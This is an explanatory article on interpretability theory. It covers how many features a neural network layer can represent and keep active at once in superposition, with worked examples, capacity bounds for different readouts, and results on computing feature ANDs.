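# How many features a neural network can keep active at once

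## What is being counted

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers and transforms them through a series of layers to produce an output. The list that one layer holds for one piece of the input is an activation vector. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained networks, usually describe an activation vector as a mixture of features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this sentence mentions a dog", and it can be absent or present to some degree. A layer can represent far more features than it has numbers, but it cannot use them all at once because features that share numbers interfere with each other. How many can be active together before the interference becomes too great depends on how many features the layer represents for its size, which features tend to occur together, and how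 the rest of the network uses them.

### One vector for every token and layer

Most of the interest is in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's initial embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds the result of its computation back in. Attention layers move information between positions, and MLP layers, which are blocks of neurons, process each position separately.

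The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that at layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain 100 neurons for every dimension of the stream, and the later layers contain about as many. All of these neurons pass information through the same stream.

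Capacity here means the number of features that can be active at once in a single activation vector. A model with 96 layers, the depth of GPT-3, produces about 96,000 such vectors for a 1,000-token text, counting the residual stream once per layer. Each vector has its own set of active features, and attention lets the model use at one position what it computed at another. A limit on one vector therefore restricts what is available at one position and layer, not how much of a long document the model can draw on.

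### Features as directions

The standard picture of what an activation vector contains comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Feature i has a direction aᵢ, which is a fixed vector, and a strength zᵢ, which changes with the input. The activation vector x is the weighted sum

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

On any one input, most of the strengths are zero. A French recipe might activate directions for French, food and instructions, and the vector is the sum of those three directions, each scaled by its strength. The step from features to vector is linear, even though the features can be complicated functions of the text.

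This hypothesis, called the linear representation hypothesis, fits some properties better than others. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists sentiment, truthfulness and the latitude of places among the properties that researchers have found along directions. Days of the week lie on a circle instead, and some models arrange numbers in a spiral. The fit also depends on which feature researchers look for. In a network that had learned the board game Othello, linear probes (linear readouts that an experimenter fits to predict a named property) told black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but told "my stone" from "your stone" with 99% accuracy.

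Nobody has a settled definition of a feature, so any count of features depends on the definition chosen. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and worked with the idea that a feature is a property that gets its own neuron in a large enough network, but they warned against committing to any definition too early.

### Width, dictionary size and active count

The width, d, is the number of dimensions of the layer's activation vector. The dictionary size, m, is the number of features the layer has directions for, whether or not they are active. The active count, k, is the number of features with nonzero strength in one activation vector.

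A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If the number of features, m, is larger than d, some directions must overlap, and reading one feature then picks up a little of the others, an error called interference. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, along overlapping directions, while keeping their values recoverable. The definition requires recoverability because anyone can assign a million directions to a small layer if nothing needs to read them. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) sets two precise conditions for superposition. First, every feature in the set must overlap with at least one other, and second, a single readout must recover each feature to within a stated tolerance. The paper measures recovery by R², the share of a feature's variance that the readout explains. An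 R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

Neurons can respond to several features without superposition, though the two phenomena are easy to confuse. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) describes two features that lie along the perpendicular axes of two neurons, then rotates both features by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the feature directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere with each other.

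"How many features does the network know?" is a question about m. "How many can it use at once?" is a question about k, and the answer is much smaller. To see why, give every direction length 1 and read feature i by taking the inner product of x with aᵢ. The result is

zᵢ + (the sum over every other feature j of zⱼ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩)

where ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩ is the overlap of two directions. An inactive feature has zⱼ = 0 and adds nothing, however many inactive features there are. A bigger dictionary costs little on a given input as long as the new directions overlap only slightly with the old ones, and, as Shi and colleagues note, the number of directions that fit at a fixed small overlap grows exponentially with the width.

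When a feature is read, every other active feature adds an error term. With overlaps of 0.05, one other feature active at full strength shifts the reading by 0.05, which is harmless. Twenty such features shifting it in the same direction change it by 1, as much as the feature itself would. Usually some raise the reading and others lower it, so much of the error cancels. A worst-case guarantee, which covers every possible set of k active features, is therefore stricter than a typical-case guarantee, which covers most sets.

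*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual ordering, in which the number of active features, k, is far below the number of dimensions, d, which is far below the total number of features, m, which is far below the number of possible combinations of active features. A layer with 1,000 dimensions, 10,000 features and at most ten active at a time has around 10³³ such combinations. Superposition is useful when this ordering holds, but the ordering is a modelling assumption, and whether a real layer satisfies it has to be measured.

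### Three ways to read a feature

The number of features a network can keep active at once depends on how the features are read. For example, three yes-or-no features can share a single dimension if their "directions" are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. If the stored number is 0.625, it can only be 1/2 + 1/8, so the first and third features are on and the second is off. With unlimited precision, one dimension could hold any number of features this way, all of them active at once. Shi and colleagues make the general point that a finite width doesn't limit the number of distinguishable messages unless precision is also limited. But a neuron in the next layer can't decode binary digits. It takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function, so the relevant capacity is the number of features that can be active at once and still be read in roughly that way.

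A linear readout treats the weighted sum itself, the inner product of x with a probe vector bᵢ, as the value of feature i. The probe vector need not equal the feature's own direction aᵢ.

A thresholded readout adds a constant, usually negative, and then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A negative constant pushes small amounts of interference below zero, so the ReLU removes them. It also lowers the readings of active features, so the readout has to either scale those readings back up or report only whether each feature is present.

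A sparse search instead looks through all the combinations of features that would produce exactly this x for one that uses few features. The common version, basis pursuit, picks the combination with the smallest sum of absolute strengths. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) contrasts this with linear readouts, because a layer can store features linearly without their being linearly readable. The theorems establish how much the required width differs between the two methods, but two very small examples already show a difference.

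### Two features in one dimension

Suppose a layer has one dimension (d = 1) and represents two features (m = 2), "the text is French" and "the text contains computer code". Each feature has strength 1 when present and 0 when absent, and each is present with probability p, independently of the other. French gets the direction +1 and code gets −1, so the layer stores the number x = French − code. Elhage and colleagues found that small trained networks use such opposite-sign pairs, and Shi and colleagues work out the arithmetic.

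The thresholded readout takes ReLU(x) for French and ReLU(−x) for code. The best linear readout for French turns out to be p + x/2. With p = 0.01 the four cases are:

| French | Code | How often | Stored x | ReLU reading of French | Best linear reading of French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | 98.01% | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| present | absent | 0.99% | 1 | 1 | 0.51 |
| absent | present | 0.99% | −1 | 0 | −0.49 |
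| present | present | 0.01% | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

The ReLU reading is exactly right in the first three rows and wrong in the last, where the two features cancel. Its mean squared error is the probability of that row, p². The variance of the feature is p(1 − p), so R² = 1 − p/(1 − p). This is about 0.99 at p = 0.01 and approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

The best R² a linear readout can reach is one half at any p, because French and code each contribute half the variance of x, which makes the squared correlation between French and x one half. In the table, the linear readout gives about half the correct value when French is present, and about minus a half when only code is present. A poor linear probe score is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing from a layer.

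Sharing the dimension still gives a lower error than using it for one feature alone, as long as p is below one half. If the layer stored French perfectly and always reported code as absent, the total expected squared error would be p. When the two features share the dimension and it is read with the ReLU, the total is 2p², which is fifty times smaller at p = 0.01.

This layer handles both features very well on average over inputs, with a score of 0.99, but it can keep only one active at a time (k = 1). When an input contains both features, the layer stores the same number as when it contains neither, so no readout can tell the two cases apart.

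### Three colours in a plane

Ivanitskiy and colleagues represent three features in two dimensions. The features are the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour, none of which can be negative. Their directions are 120 degrees apart, the furthest apart that three directions in a plane can be, with red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2). The overlap between any two is −1/2.

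Suppose only red is active, with strength t. The inner products with the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which gives t, 0 and 0, so the readout is exact at every strength.

With red and green both at strength 1, the inner products are 1/2 for red, 1/2 for green and −1 for blue. After the ReLU, red and green are correctly read as present and blue as absent, but red and green are read at half their strengths. Unequal strengths are worse. With red at 1 and green at 0.4, the inner products are 0.8 for red and −0.1 for green, and the ReLU sets green's reading to 0.

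A sparse search recovers both of these mixtures exactly. Each point in the plane is produced by only one mixture of at most two colours with nonnegative strengths, so a search restricted to such mixtures finds the right one.

No method can reliably recover three active colours from their combined vector. At equal strength, the three directions sum to (0, 0), the vector for no colour at all. Adding the same amount of red, green and blue to any colour also leaves its vector unchanged. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give the example of a dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3), which have the same vector. A sparse search on salmon returns dark red, because dark red uses one active colour instead of three.

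The limit on k in this layer is 1 if the thresholded readout has to recover strengths, 2 if each colour is either on or off and only presence matters, and 2 for a sparse search even when strengths vary. The example also shows that keeping every pair of directions well apart does not by itself make their sums readable.

### What "independent" can mean

People often put the capacity question as "how many independent features", and the word has at least three meanings that come apart in practice.

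Independence can also be statistical, meaning that the presence of one feature doesn't help predict the presence of the other. *Toy* calculations usually assume this, but it constantly fails in real text. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to compress lists of the words in a passage and found that the direction for "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". Because the two words tend to occur together, the interference pushed the reading towards the right answer. Statistics also affect what counts as one feature. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) treats a cluster as several features if it splits into statistically independent parts, as a location might split into latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. By that rule, a hundred dog breeds add a hundred to m but at most one to k.

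Independence can also mean that features can vary separately. Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense, a definition restated in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025). Ideally, moving the activation vector along one concept's direction would then leave the other concept unchanged. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes the directions in this ideal case as perpendicular under a suitable measure of angle. But Lee and colleagues caution that even random concepts have nearly perpendicular directions in a high-dimensional space, so finding perpendicular directions is only limited evidence that two concepts are separable.

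Finally, it can mean that a readout can recover each feature without error from the other. The features' directions don't have to be perpendicular for this. Garg and colleagues illustrate it with "cat" and "happy". In a version with simpler numbers, cat is at (1, 0) and happy is at (1, 1), 45 degrees apart. The probe (1, −1) gives 1 on cat and 0 on happy, while the probe (0, 1) gives 0 on cat and 1 on happy. Both readings are exact for any mixture because each probe is perpendicular to the *other* feature's direction. This works for every mixture only when m is no larger than d. When m is larger, no set of linear probes can cancel all the interference, so recovery also depends on sparsity.

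In the one-dimensional layer example, French and code are independent in the data by construction. But adding code to a French text moves x from 1 to 0, so x no longer indicates French, and no linear probe can separate the two.

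## How many active features can be read back: the theorems

Interference grows with the number of active features, at a rate that depends on the features' directions. Random directions are the easiest case to calculate. Trained networks don't place features at random, but the random case gives a baseline, and the proofs of several of the theorems use it.

### The noise in one reading

Each direction has d entries, each chosen at random to be +1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability, so its length is exactly 1. The overlap of two different directions is an average of d random signs, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. In a layer of width d = 4,096, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016.

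A feature's reading is the inner product of x with that feature's direction. When k features are on at strength 1, the reading of a feature that is off should be 0, but it is actually a sum of k overlaps, each with variance 1/d. The overlaps have independent signs, so their variances add, and the reading has a standard deviation of √(k/d). The reading of a feature that is on is 1 plus noise from the other k − 1 features.

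Suppose the layer has directions for a million features and a readout counts a feature as present when its reading exceeds 1/2. An inactive feature that crosses the threshold is a false alarm. If the readings behave like independent Gaussian variables, the expected number of false alarms is a million times the chance that one of them crosses:

| Active features (k) | Noise, √(k/d) | Threshold in standard deviations | Expected false alarms |
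|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.078 | 6.4 | 0.0001 |
| 50 | 0.110 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 3.2 | 700 |

Doubling the number of active features, k, from 50 to 100 multiplies the false alarms by more than 200, because the tail of a Gaussian falls off steeply. The expected number of false alarms reaches one at about k = 45. Dictionary size matters much less. With ten million features instead of one million, the expected number reaches one at about k = 38.

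At k = 100 the readout still finds nearly all of the active features, but it also reports 700 inactive ones as active. With the threshold raised to 0.7, it reports only about four inactive features as active and misses about three of the hundred active ones. So the limit depends on the threshold and on which errors count.

*The Ball and the Box* (2026) gives this dependence as a formula. To first order, k active features can be read back from a layer of width d if the dictionary size m satisfies log m ≤ d/(2ck), where log is the natural logarithm and the constant c depends on the error criterion and the bias. For reliable recovery of features, c is 1, which allows k up to about 148 in the example. The Gaussian estimate with a threshold of 1/2 corresponds to c = 4, which allows k up to about 37. At k = 37, changing c from 4 to 1 raises the maximum dictionary size from a million features to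 about 10²⁴, because m depends exponentially on 1/c. First-order formulas can be inaccurate at realistic widths, however. With 148 active features in this layer, a threshold high enough to leave only one expected false alarm would miss about 30% of the active features.

### Fitting many directions into a layer

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984 is the standard reference for how many nearly perpendicular directions fit into a layer. It shows that a random projection can map m points into on the order of log m dimensions while barely changing the distances between them. Projecting m perpendicular vectors this way gives m nearly perpendicular ones.

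Garg and colleagues prove this directly with the random signs used above. The chance that one pair of directions overlaps by more than μ is at most 2·exp(−dμ²/2). Among m directions there are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair overlaps that much is below m²·exp(−dμ²/2). When this bound is below 1, some choice of signs keeps every overlap at most μ. The layer therefore has room for about exp(dμ²/4) directions, which is exponential in the width d.

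That doesn't mean that many of them can be active together. If every overlap is below μ, k active features can shift a reading by almost kμ when their errors all have the same sign. Keeping the shift below 1/2 for every active set requires overlaps of at most 1/(2k), and the number of directions that fit falls very quickly as the permitted overlap shrinks. For d = 4,096, the formula gives:

| Active features (k) | Largest permitted overlap | Directions that fit |
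|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 0.17 | 2 × 10¹² |
| 4 | 0.125 | 9 million |
| 5 | 0.10 | 28,000 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 13 |

The last row adds nothing, since 4,096 perpendicular directions fit anyway. With a dictionary of a million features, packing alone therefore guarantees that four active features can be read back in the worst case, compared with about 45 from the noise calculation for the same layer.

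Could a cleverer arrangement than random signs do much better? The Welch bound limits how far anyone can improve the overlaps. Put all the overlaps into an m × m table, with the ones on the diagonal. The directions live in d dimensions, so the table has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, and these must add up to m. Their squares are smallest when all d of them are equal, which makes the sum of the squared entries at least m²/d. After subtracting the m diagonal ones, the squared overlaps add up to at least m(m − d)/d. Some pair must then overlap by at least

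√((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.0156, almost exactly the typical overlap of random directions. The largest overlap among random directions is roughly 0.12, so an ideal arrangement would reduce the overlap of the worst pairs without changing the average.

An arrangement that reaches the bound for every pair is an equiangular tight frame, a set of unit vectors whose overlaps all have the same size and which cover the space evenly. The three colour directions in a plane are an example. Such frames are rare, and Gerzon's bound limits them to at most d(d + 1)/2 directions, a number that grows far more slowly than exponentially.

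A low average overlap is also weak evidence that a layer can distinguish its features. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give the example of a layer that uses the same d perpendicular directions several times. Its average squared overlap is as small as the Welch argument allows, but it cannot distinguish features that share a direction. They also find that random directions come within 0.05% of the minimum at every shape they tried, so a layer can get this close without training.

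### Searching for a sparse explanation

So far each feature had its own separate readout. A search that considers all the features jointly can cope with many more active ones.

If no 2k feature directions in a layer can cancel each other, only one list of strengths using at most k features can produce a given activation vector. If two different lists produced the same vector, their difference would use at most 2k features and produce the zero vector, so those directions would cancel. (Three directions cancelled in the colour example, which is why no readout could recover three active colours.) Random directions in d dimensions almost never cancel unless there are more than d of them, so in principle k could be as large as d/2. But finding 50 active features out of a million by trying every set would mean checking about 10²³⁵ sets.

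Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, removes the need to try every possible set of active features. In 2006 Candès, Tao, Donoho and others proved results that Garg and colleagues restate for neural networks. With a width of order k log(m/k), the features can be given directions that let basis pursuit, which ordinary optimisation software can run, recover the strengths of every set of k features exactly. Apart from the logarithm, the required width grows in proportion to k. Shi and colleagues point out that k log(m/k) is also the order of the number of bits needed to specify which k of the m features are active.

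The theorem requires more than small pairwise overlaps between directions. The standard condition, restricted isometry, is that every sparse combination of directions has nearly the length it would have if the directions were perpendicular. Suitable random directions satisfy it. A proof that uses only the largest pairwise overlap can't guarantee recovery of more than about √d active features in a large dictionary, even in layers where the search recovers many more.

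*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) includes both requirements in its version of the linear representation hypothesis, which assumes that strengths are sparse and nonnegative and that the set of directions is well-behaved. Its first theorem bears on whether k is a definite number, since a different dictionary might give a different count for the same activations. In the paper's informal version, any dictionary with one fewer entry that still describes every situation perfectly must use twice as many entries for some situation.

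The next layer probably couldn't use a representation that only a sparse search can read, because basis pursuit is usually iterative. Shi and colleagues report that interpretability researchers have used this argument to justify restricting their own readouts, but nobody seems to have tested it directly. Compressed sensing therefore shows what the activation vector contains, but the next layer may be able to use much less of it.

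### One linear readout for every active set

Garg and colleagues ask how wide a layer must be if each feature has a single fixed probe vector, and the probe has to give the feature's strength to within an error ε for every set of k active features. The strengths can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. They show that a width of order k² log m is enough, and that a width of order

(k²/log k) · log(m/k)

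is necessary. So the width has to grow nearly with the square of k, where a sparse search needs only growth in proportion to k. The dependence on m is still logarithmic, which leaves room for exponentially many features when k is small.

The sufficient width comes from the packing argument, with overlaps kept below ε/k. Proving the necessary width requires showing that no choice of directions and probes works at a smaller width. The proof starts from the m × m table of responses ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩, which measure how much the probe for feature i responds to feature j. A perfect readout would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its table would have rank m, meaning that no row is a combination of the others. The real table has rank at most d, because the directions and probes are d-dimensional vectors.

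When feature i is active alone, its probe must read nearly 1, so the diagonal entries are close to 1. Alon proved that an n × n table with ones on the diagonal and all other entries smaller than μ must have rank at least of order log n / (μ² log(1/μ)). With μ = ε/k, this is of order (k²/log k) · log n for a fixed error. If the layer is narrower than that, at least one off-diagonal entry must exceed ε/k.

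One such entry does little harm because ε/k is a small error, so the proof needs k of them in the same row. To find them, Garg and colleagues apply Alon's theorem to every smaller table made from r = m/(4k + 1) of the features. Each smaller table also has rank at most d, so every group of r features contains an interfering pair. With a million features and k = 10, r is about 24,000.

The proof then uses a graph with a point for each feature and a line between every two features that interfere by more than ε/k in at least one direction. Any group of r points contains at least two joined by a line, so by Turán's theorem the graph has at least m²/(2r) − m/2 lines. Each line corresponds to at least one large entry in the table. Since the table has m rows, some row must contain at least 2k large entries, by the pigeonhole principle.

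Among those 2k entries, at least k have the same sign. Suppose k features with same-sign entries are active at full strength and feature i is off. The reading for feature i should be 0, but k errors larger than ε/k add up to more than ε. The readout fails on a permitted input, so the layer must be wider than assumed.

Shi and colleagues add that the lower bound holds when the error is fixed below 1/2, the dictionary is large, and k grows no faster than log m. Both bounds leave out constant multipliers, so they describe how the required width grows but not the capacity of a particular layer.

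### Separate directions for storing and reading

Only the probes have to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions, as with "cat" and "happy". The directions themselves can be close to each other, so a proof can't just show that too many directions in too small a space must crowd together.

Garg and colleagues give an extreme example. They start with a set of nearly perpendicular vectors, made up of one vector cᵢ for each feature and two extra vectors, a* and b*. Feature i gets the direction cᵢ + λa* and the probe cᵢ + λb*. With λ = 3, any two feature directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, as do any two probes, but a feature's probe and its direction have a similarity of only about 0.1. The readout still works because a* is nearly perpendicular to every probe and b* to every feature direction, so the large shared parts add almost nothing to a reading.

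The required width still grows as k² log m, although setting λ = 3 multiplies it by 256 in the proof. The arrangement also depends on long vectors. If all directions and probes have length at most 1 and the permitted error is small, each probe must point nearly along its own feature's direction, and the directions of different features must be nearly perpendicular.

This matters for sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. For each dictionary entry, the autoencoder learns one vector to detect it and another to write it back, and the two often differ. Garg and colleagues argue that neither has to be the feature's one true direction, since a feature can have one vector for storage and another for reading.

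### Adding a bias and an activation function

Adding a bias and a nonlinearity does not avoid the quadratic growth if the guarantee must hold in the worst case. Garg and colleagues consider features that are either on or off, and require only that the readout be above a threshold when the feature is on and at or below it when the feature is off. Nearly the same proof gives the same lower bound for this easier task. The bound also holds when the readout passes through a ReLU or any other activation function that never decreases. Such a function never reverses the order of two readings, so if its output separates "on" from "off", the weighted sum already did.

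This is consistent with the French-and-code example. A ReLU readout scored far better there than any linear one, but those scores were averages over inputs, and the ReLU did not improve the readout on the input where both features were active.

### Almost every set, or every set

Ivanitskiy and colleagues study a ReLU readout with a bias, which reads each on-or-off feature along its own direction. The readout succeeds if its output is positive for exactly the active features. They prove some results for randomly drawn sets of active features and others for every possible set.

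In the random version, each feature is active independently with probability k/m, so k is the expected number active. When the directions form a tight frame and no two of them overlap much, the readout finds exactly the right set with high probability for k up to order d/log m. The proof recovers the noise formula from the start of this section using the randomness in which features are active, so the directions don't need to be random. In a tight frame, the squared overlaps of one feature with all m directions (including itself) add up to m/d. Each of the other features contributes with probability k/m, so the variance of the interference is about k/d.

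The theorem's constants are conservative. For a million features, a width of 4,096 and a 1% chance of failure, it requires every overlap to be below about 0.04, which random directions don't satisfy. If every overlap were at the Welch minimum, the theorem would guarantee readout for k = 16 active features. The Gaussian estimate of about 45 is probably closer to the number such a layer could handle, but it's an approximation without a guarantee.

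Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an exact test for whether thresholds can read back every possible active set of up to k features. For each feature, the test adds up the k largest positive overlaps, which give the feature's highest possible reading when it is off. It then adds the sizes of the k − 1 most negative overlaps, which give the most that other features can subtract when it is on. If the total is smaller than the squared length of the feature's direction, some threshold separates on from off. The layer passes if every feature does. Given the directions, the test takes little more than sorting a list for each feature, whereas the corresponding condition for sparse search is hard to check.

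For an equiangular tight frame, the test limits k to order √d. For Gaussian random directions, there is a proof that a k of order √(d/log m) is safe with high probability and that no k much above √d is.

One of their illustrations shows how different the two kinds of guarantee are. It uses an equiangular frame with 50 features in 25 dimensions, where every overlap is 1/7 or −1/7. The total in the test is 5/7 for k = 3, which passes, and 7/7 for k = 4, which fails. The worst-case limit is therefore 3, and some sets of four active features break this layer. Yet the illustration has six active features, and the ReLU readout identifies all of them with no false alarms.

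### Why the results agree

Ivanitskiy and colleagues seem to allow the number of active features, k, to grow nearly in proportion to the width, d, with a ReLU, while Garg and colleagues prove that a ReLU can't do better than roughly √d. The two results cover different active sets. Overlaps between features in a large dictionary are typically about 1/√d. If k of them have random signs, they mostly cancel and leave an error of about √(k/d), which stays small until k is a sizeable fraction of d. If all k have the same sign, they add up to k/√d, which reaches 1 at k = √d. With a width of 4,096, sixty-four active features with typical overlaps of 1/64, all of the same sign, are enough to make an inactive feature look active.

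An adversary can choose active features that overlap unusually strongly with an inactive one. In the million-feature layer, the eight features that overlap most with a given feature have overlaps averaging about 0.07. Activating all eight pushes that feature's reading past 1/2 even though it is inactive, so the worst-case limit for this readout is below eight. Such sets are rare, though, and a random set of 25 active features produces a false alarm less than once in 10,000 draws.

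The logarithms appear because the readout has to work for all m features at once, and a larger dictionary contains more extreme overlaps. The table compares how the expressions grow for a million features. All omit constants, so the numbers show relative growth, not layer widths.

| Readout | Active sets covered | Width grows as | k = 10 | k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse search | every set | k log(m/k) | 115 | 312 |
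| ReLU with bias | almost every set | k log m | 138 | 414 |
| Linear, or ReLU with bias | every set (necessary) | (k²/log k) log(m/k) | 500 | 2,760 |
| Linear, or ReLU with bias | every set (sufficient) | k² log m | 1,380 | 12,400 |

The √d limit for equiangular frames is consistent with the necessary width, although it has no logarithm of the dictionary size m. These frames hold at most about d²/2 directions, and when m is only a power of d, log m and log k are of similar size and cancel in Garg and colleagues' expression, which leaves a k of order √d.

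If a language model's active sets resemble random draws, the typical-case results are more relevant than the worst-case ones, because a network can tolerate errors on inputs it almost never receives. The worst-case results matter when someone searches for inputs that cause errors, or when ordinary text keeps producing the same harmful combinations of features.

### Assumptions that trained networks may break

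The typical-case results assume that which features are active is independent of how their directions overlap. In real text, related features are often active together, and they often have related directions. Suppose 50 active features each overlap with the same inactive feature by +0.01. Each overlap is smaller than a typical random one, but because they all have the same sign, they add up and shift that feature's reading by 0.5. When overlaps share a sign like this, the error grows in proportion to k instead of its square root. Training can also reduce the error by giving opposite directions to features that rarely occur together, or by arranging overlaps so that they help, as in the December and Christmas example.

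Direct measurements also show that learned directions differ from random ones. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 released sets of directions from several model families, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from the output weights of MLP layers. Even with the best linear readout for each set, all 40 had more average squared interference than random directions of the same shape, by between 0.6% and 20%. They also compared autoencoders trained on a small language model with autoencoders trained on a copy of it with random weights. Interference in the random-weight case was within 0.7% of the minimum in all ten layers, which suggests that the excess comes from what the model learned and not from fitting an autoencoder.

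A small increase in noise can cause many more false alarms. If the 20% excess were spread evenly over the features in the million-feature example, the expected number of false alarms at k = 50 would rise from 3 to about 18. In practice, a small number of features in crowded parts of the space contribute much of the excess. Borobia and colleagues also calculated how many features must be active before each feature set contains one that no linear threshold readout can recover for every combination of active features. This happened at between 13 and 45 active features, which was 4 to 40 fewer than for random directions. These figures don't measure how many features the models keep active, because they are worst cases for a single feature and a direction in an autoencoder's dictionary may not be a feature that the network uses.

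The calculations also assume that every active feature has the same strength, but the count changes when strengths vary. They treat the activation vector as exactly a sum of feature directions, while a real one may contain other structure that adds noise to every reading. Nearly all the positive results prove that good directions exist, but not that training finds them.

Finally, the theorems require every feature in the dictionary to be readable, which a network may not need. Garg and colleagues note that the next layer contains only as many linear probes as it has neurons. An MLP layer with 16,384 neurons, four times the width in the example, could read at most 16,384 of the million features directly. If each neuron read one inactive feature with a threshold of 1/2, the 700 false alarms at k = 100 would fall to about 11. But those neurons also have to compute new features from the ones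 they read, which imposes stricter limits.

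## How many features can be computed at once

Storing a feature only requires a direction in activation space, but computing a new one requires neurons that respond to the right combination of stored features. If each neuron computed only one feature, a layer could not compute more features than it has neurons, however many it could store. A layer can compute more if each neuron helps compute several features, but the known limits on computing features this way are much tighter than the limits on storing them.

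Most of the theory uses the logical AND of two features as its test case. For example, a layer might compute "French text with code" from the features "the text is French" and "the text contains computer code". If each feature is 0 or 1, no weighted sum of French and code, even with a constant added, equals 1 when both are present and 0 in the other three cases, so the layer needs a nonlinear step. One ReLU neuron is enough, because ReLU(French + code − 1) gives the correct value in all four cases. But m features form m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so with one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would require 499,500 neurons.

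### Sharing neurons among pairs

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how to compute the AND of every pair of features with far fewer neurons than there are pairs. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the features with weight 1 and has a bias of −1. Its output is the number of active features in its subset minus one, or zero if none are active, so it fires only when at least two are active. To read "French AND code", a readout averages the outputs of all the neurons that connect to both French and code.

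Other active features also make those neurons fire, which disturbs the average. Suppose a layer has 16,384 neurons and each connects to any given feature with a probability of 5%. About 41 neurons then connect to both French and code. With ten features active at once, the readings are:

| French and code | Output of a neuron connected to both | Average reading |
|---|---|---|
| both present | 1 + the number of other active features in its subset | 1.40 |
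| one present | the number of other active features in its subset | 0.45 |
| neither present | that number minus 1, or 0 | 0.10 |

The reading is never below 1 when both features are present, so a threshold of 1 detects every true AND. A false alarm happens when the average over those 41 or so neurons reaches 1 by chance. A dictionary of 1,000 features has 499,500 pairs, or 30 ANDs per neuron, and all of them together produce about one false alarm in every ten inputs.

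The same layer does much worse with twenty active features. When only one feature of a pair is present, the average reading rises to 0.95, and more than a third of such pairs cross the threshold, producing thousands of false alarms. Raising the threshold to about 1.6 brings the errors back to a handful, because pairs with both features present now read about 1.9.

The formal result covers every set of k active features, for a fixed k. The proof uses on the order of log⁸m/ε² neurons to keep every reading within ε of the right answer. This number grows extremely slowly with m, but it isn't a practical estimate, because Shi and colleagues calculate that the logarithmic factor alone is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features, using base-2 logarithms. The method also extends to larger combinations, such as ANDs of three features, which use a bias of −2. Pairwise ANDs can also be read from a network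 with random weights, such as an untrained one, which makes probes harder to interpret.

### When the inputs already overlap

In a real layer, neurons receive an activation vector in which features such as French and code already overlap, and a neuron that connects to many features picks up interference from all of them. For a single layer with such inputs, the paper's abstract gives a width of m^(2/3), while its theorem gives √m, both up to powers of log m. Shi and colleagues list √m for the single layer and m^(2/3) for deep circuits.

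A rough estimate for random directions supports the larger width. A neuron that connects to a fraction p of the m features has a weight vector of length about √(pm), so k active features give it noise of about √(kpm/d). Each pair needs some neurons that connect to both of its features, so p can't be much smaller than 1/√d. To keep the noise below 1, d^(3/2) must then be larger than km, so d grows as m^(2/3) when k is fixed. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a width of 4,096 allows about 260,000 input features if d grows as m^(2/3), and about 17 million if it grows as √m.

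Better directions can avoid the extra noise. If each feature's direction has a positive entry for every neuron that the feature should reach and zeros elsewhere, the layer only has to subtract a constant and apply the ReLU. A corollary in the paper therefore allows m to be any fixed power of d if the directions are chosen suitably. But earlier layers have to write their features in that format.

### Keeping errors from building up

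A deep network feeds the ANDs from one layer into the next, so small errors can grow with depth. The readings have to stay close to 0 and 1 at each step, because a threshold that separates "present" from "absent" isn't enough. Hänni and colleagues prove that two features can each be separable in this way while no threshold can read their AND, even after another MLP layer. The separation may rest on tiny differences that the next computation destroys.

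ReLUs can round a reading back to 0 or 1. For example, 2·ReLU(z − 1/4) − 2·ReLU(z − 3/4) is 0 for any z up to 1/4 and 1 for any z from 3/4 upwards. This takes two neurons per feature, but a layer in superposition has more features than neurons, so the error-correction layers of Hänni and colleagues apply the rounding to random mixtures of features and then combine the results. If the interference starts out small enough, of order 1/√d, and m is no more than about d^(3/2), each such layer shrinks the interference by a large logarithmic factor.

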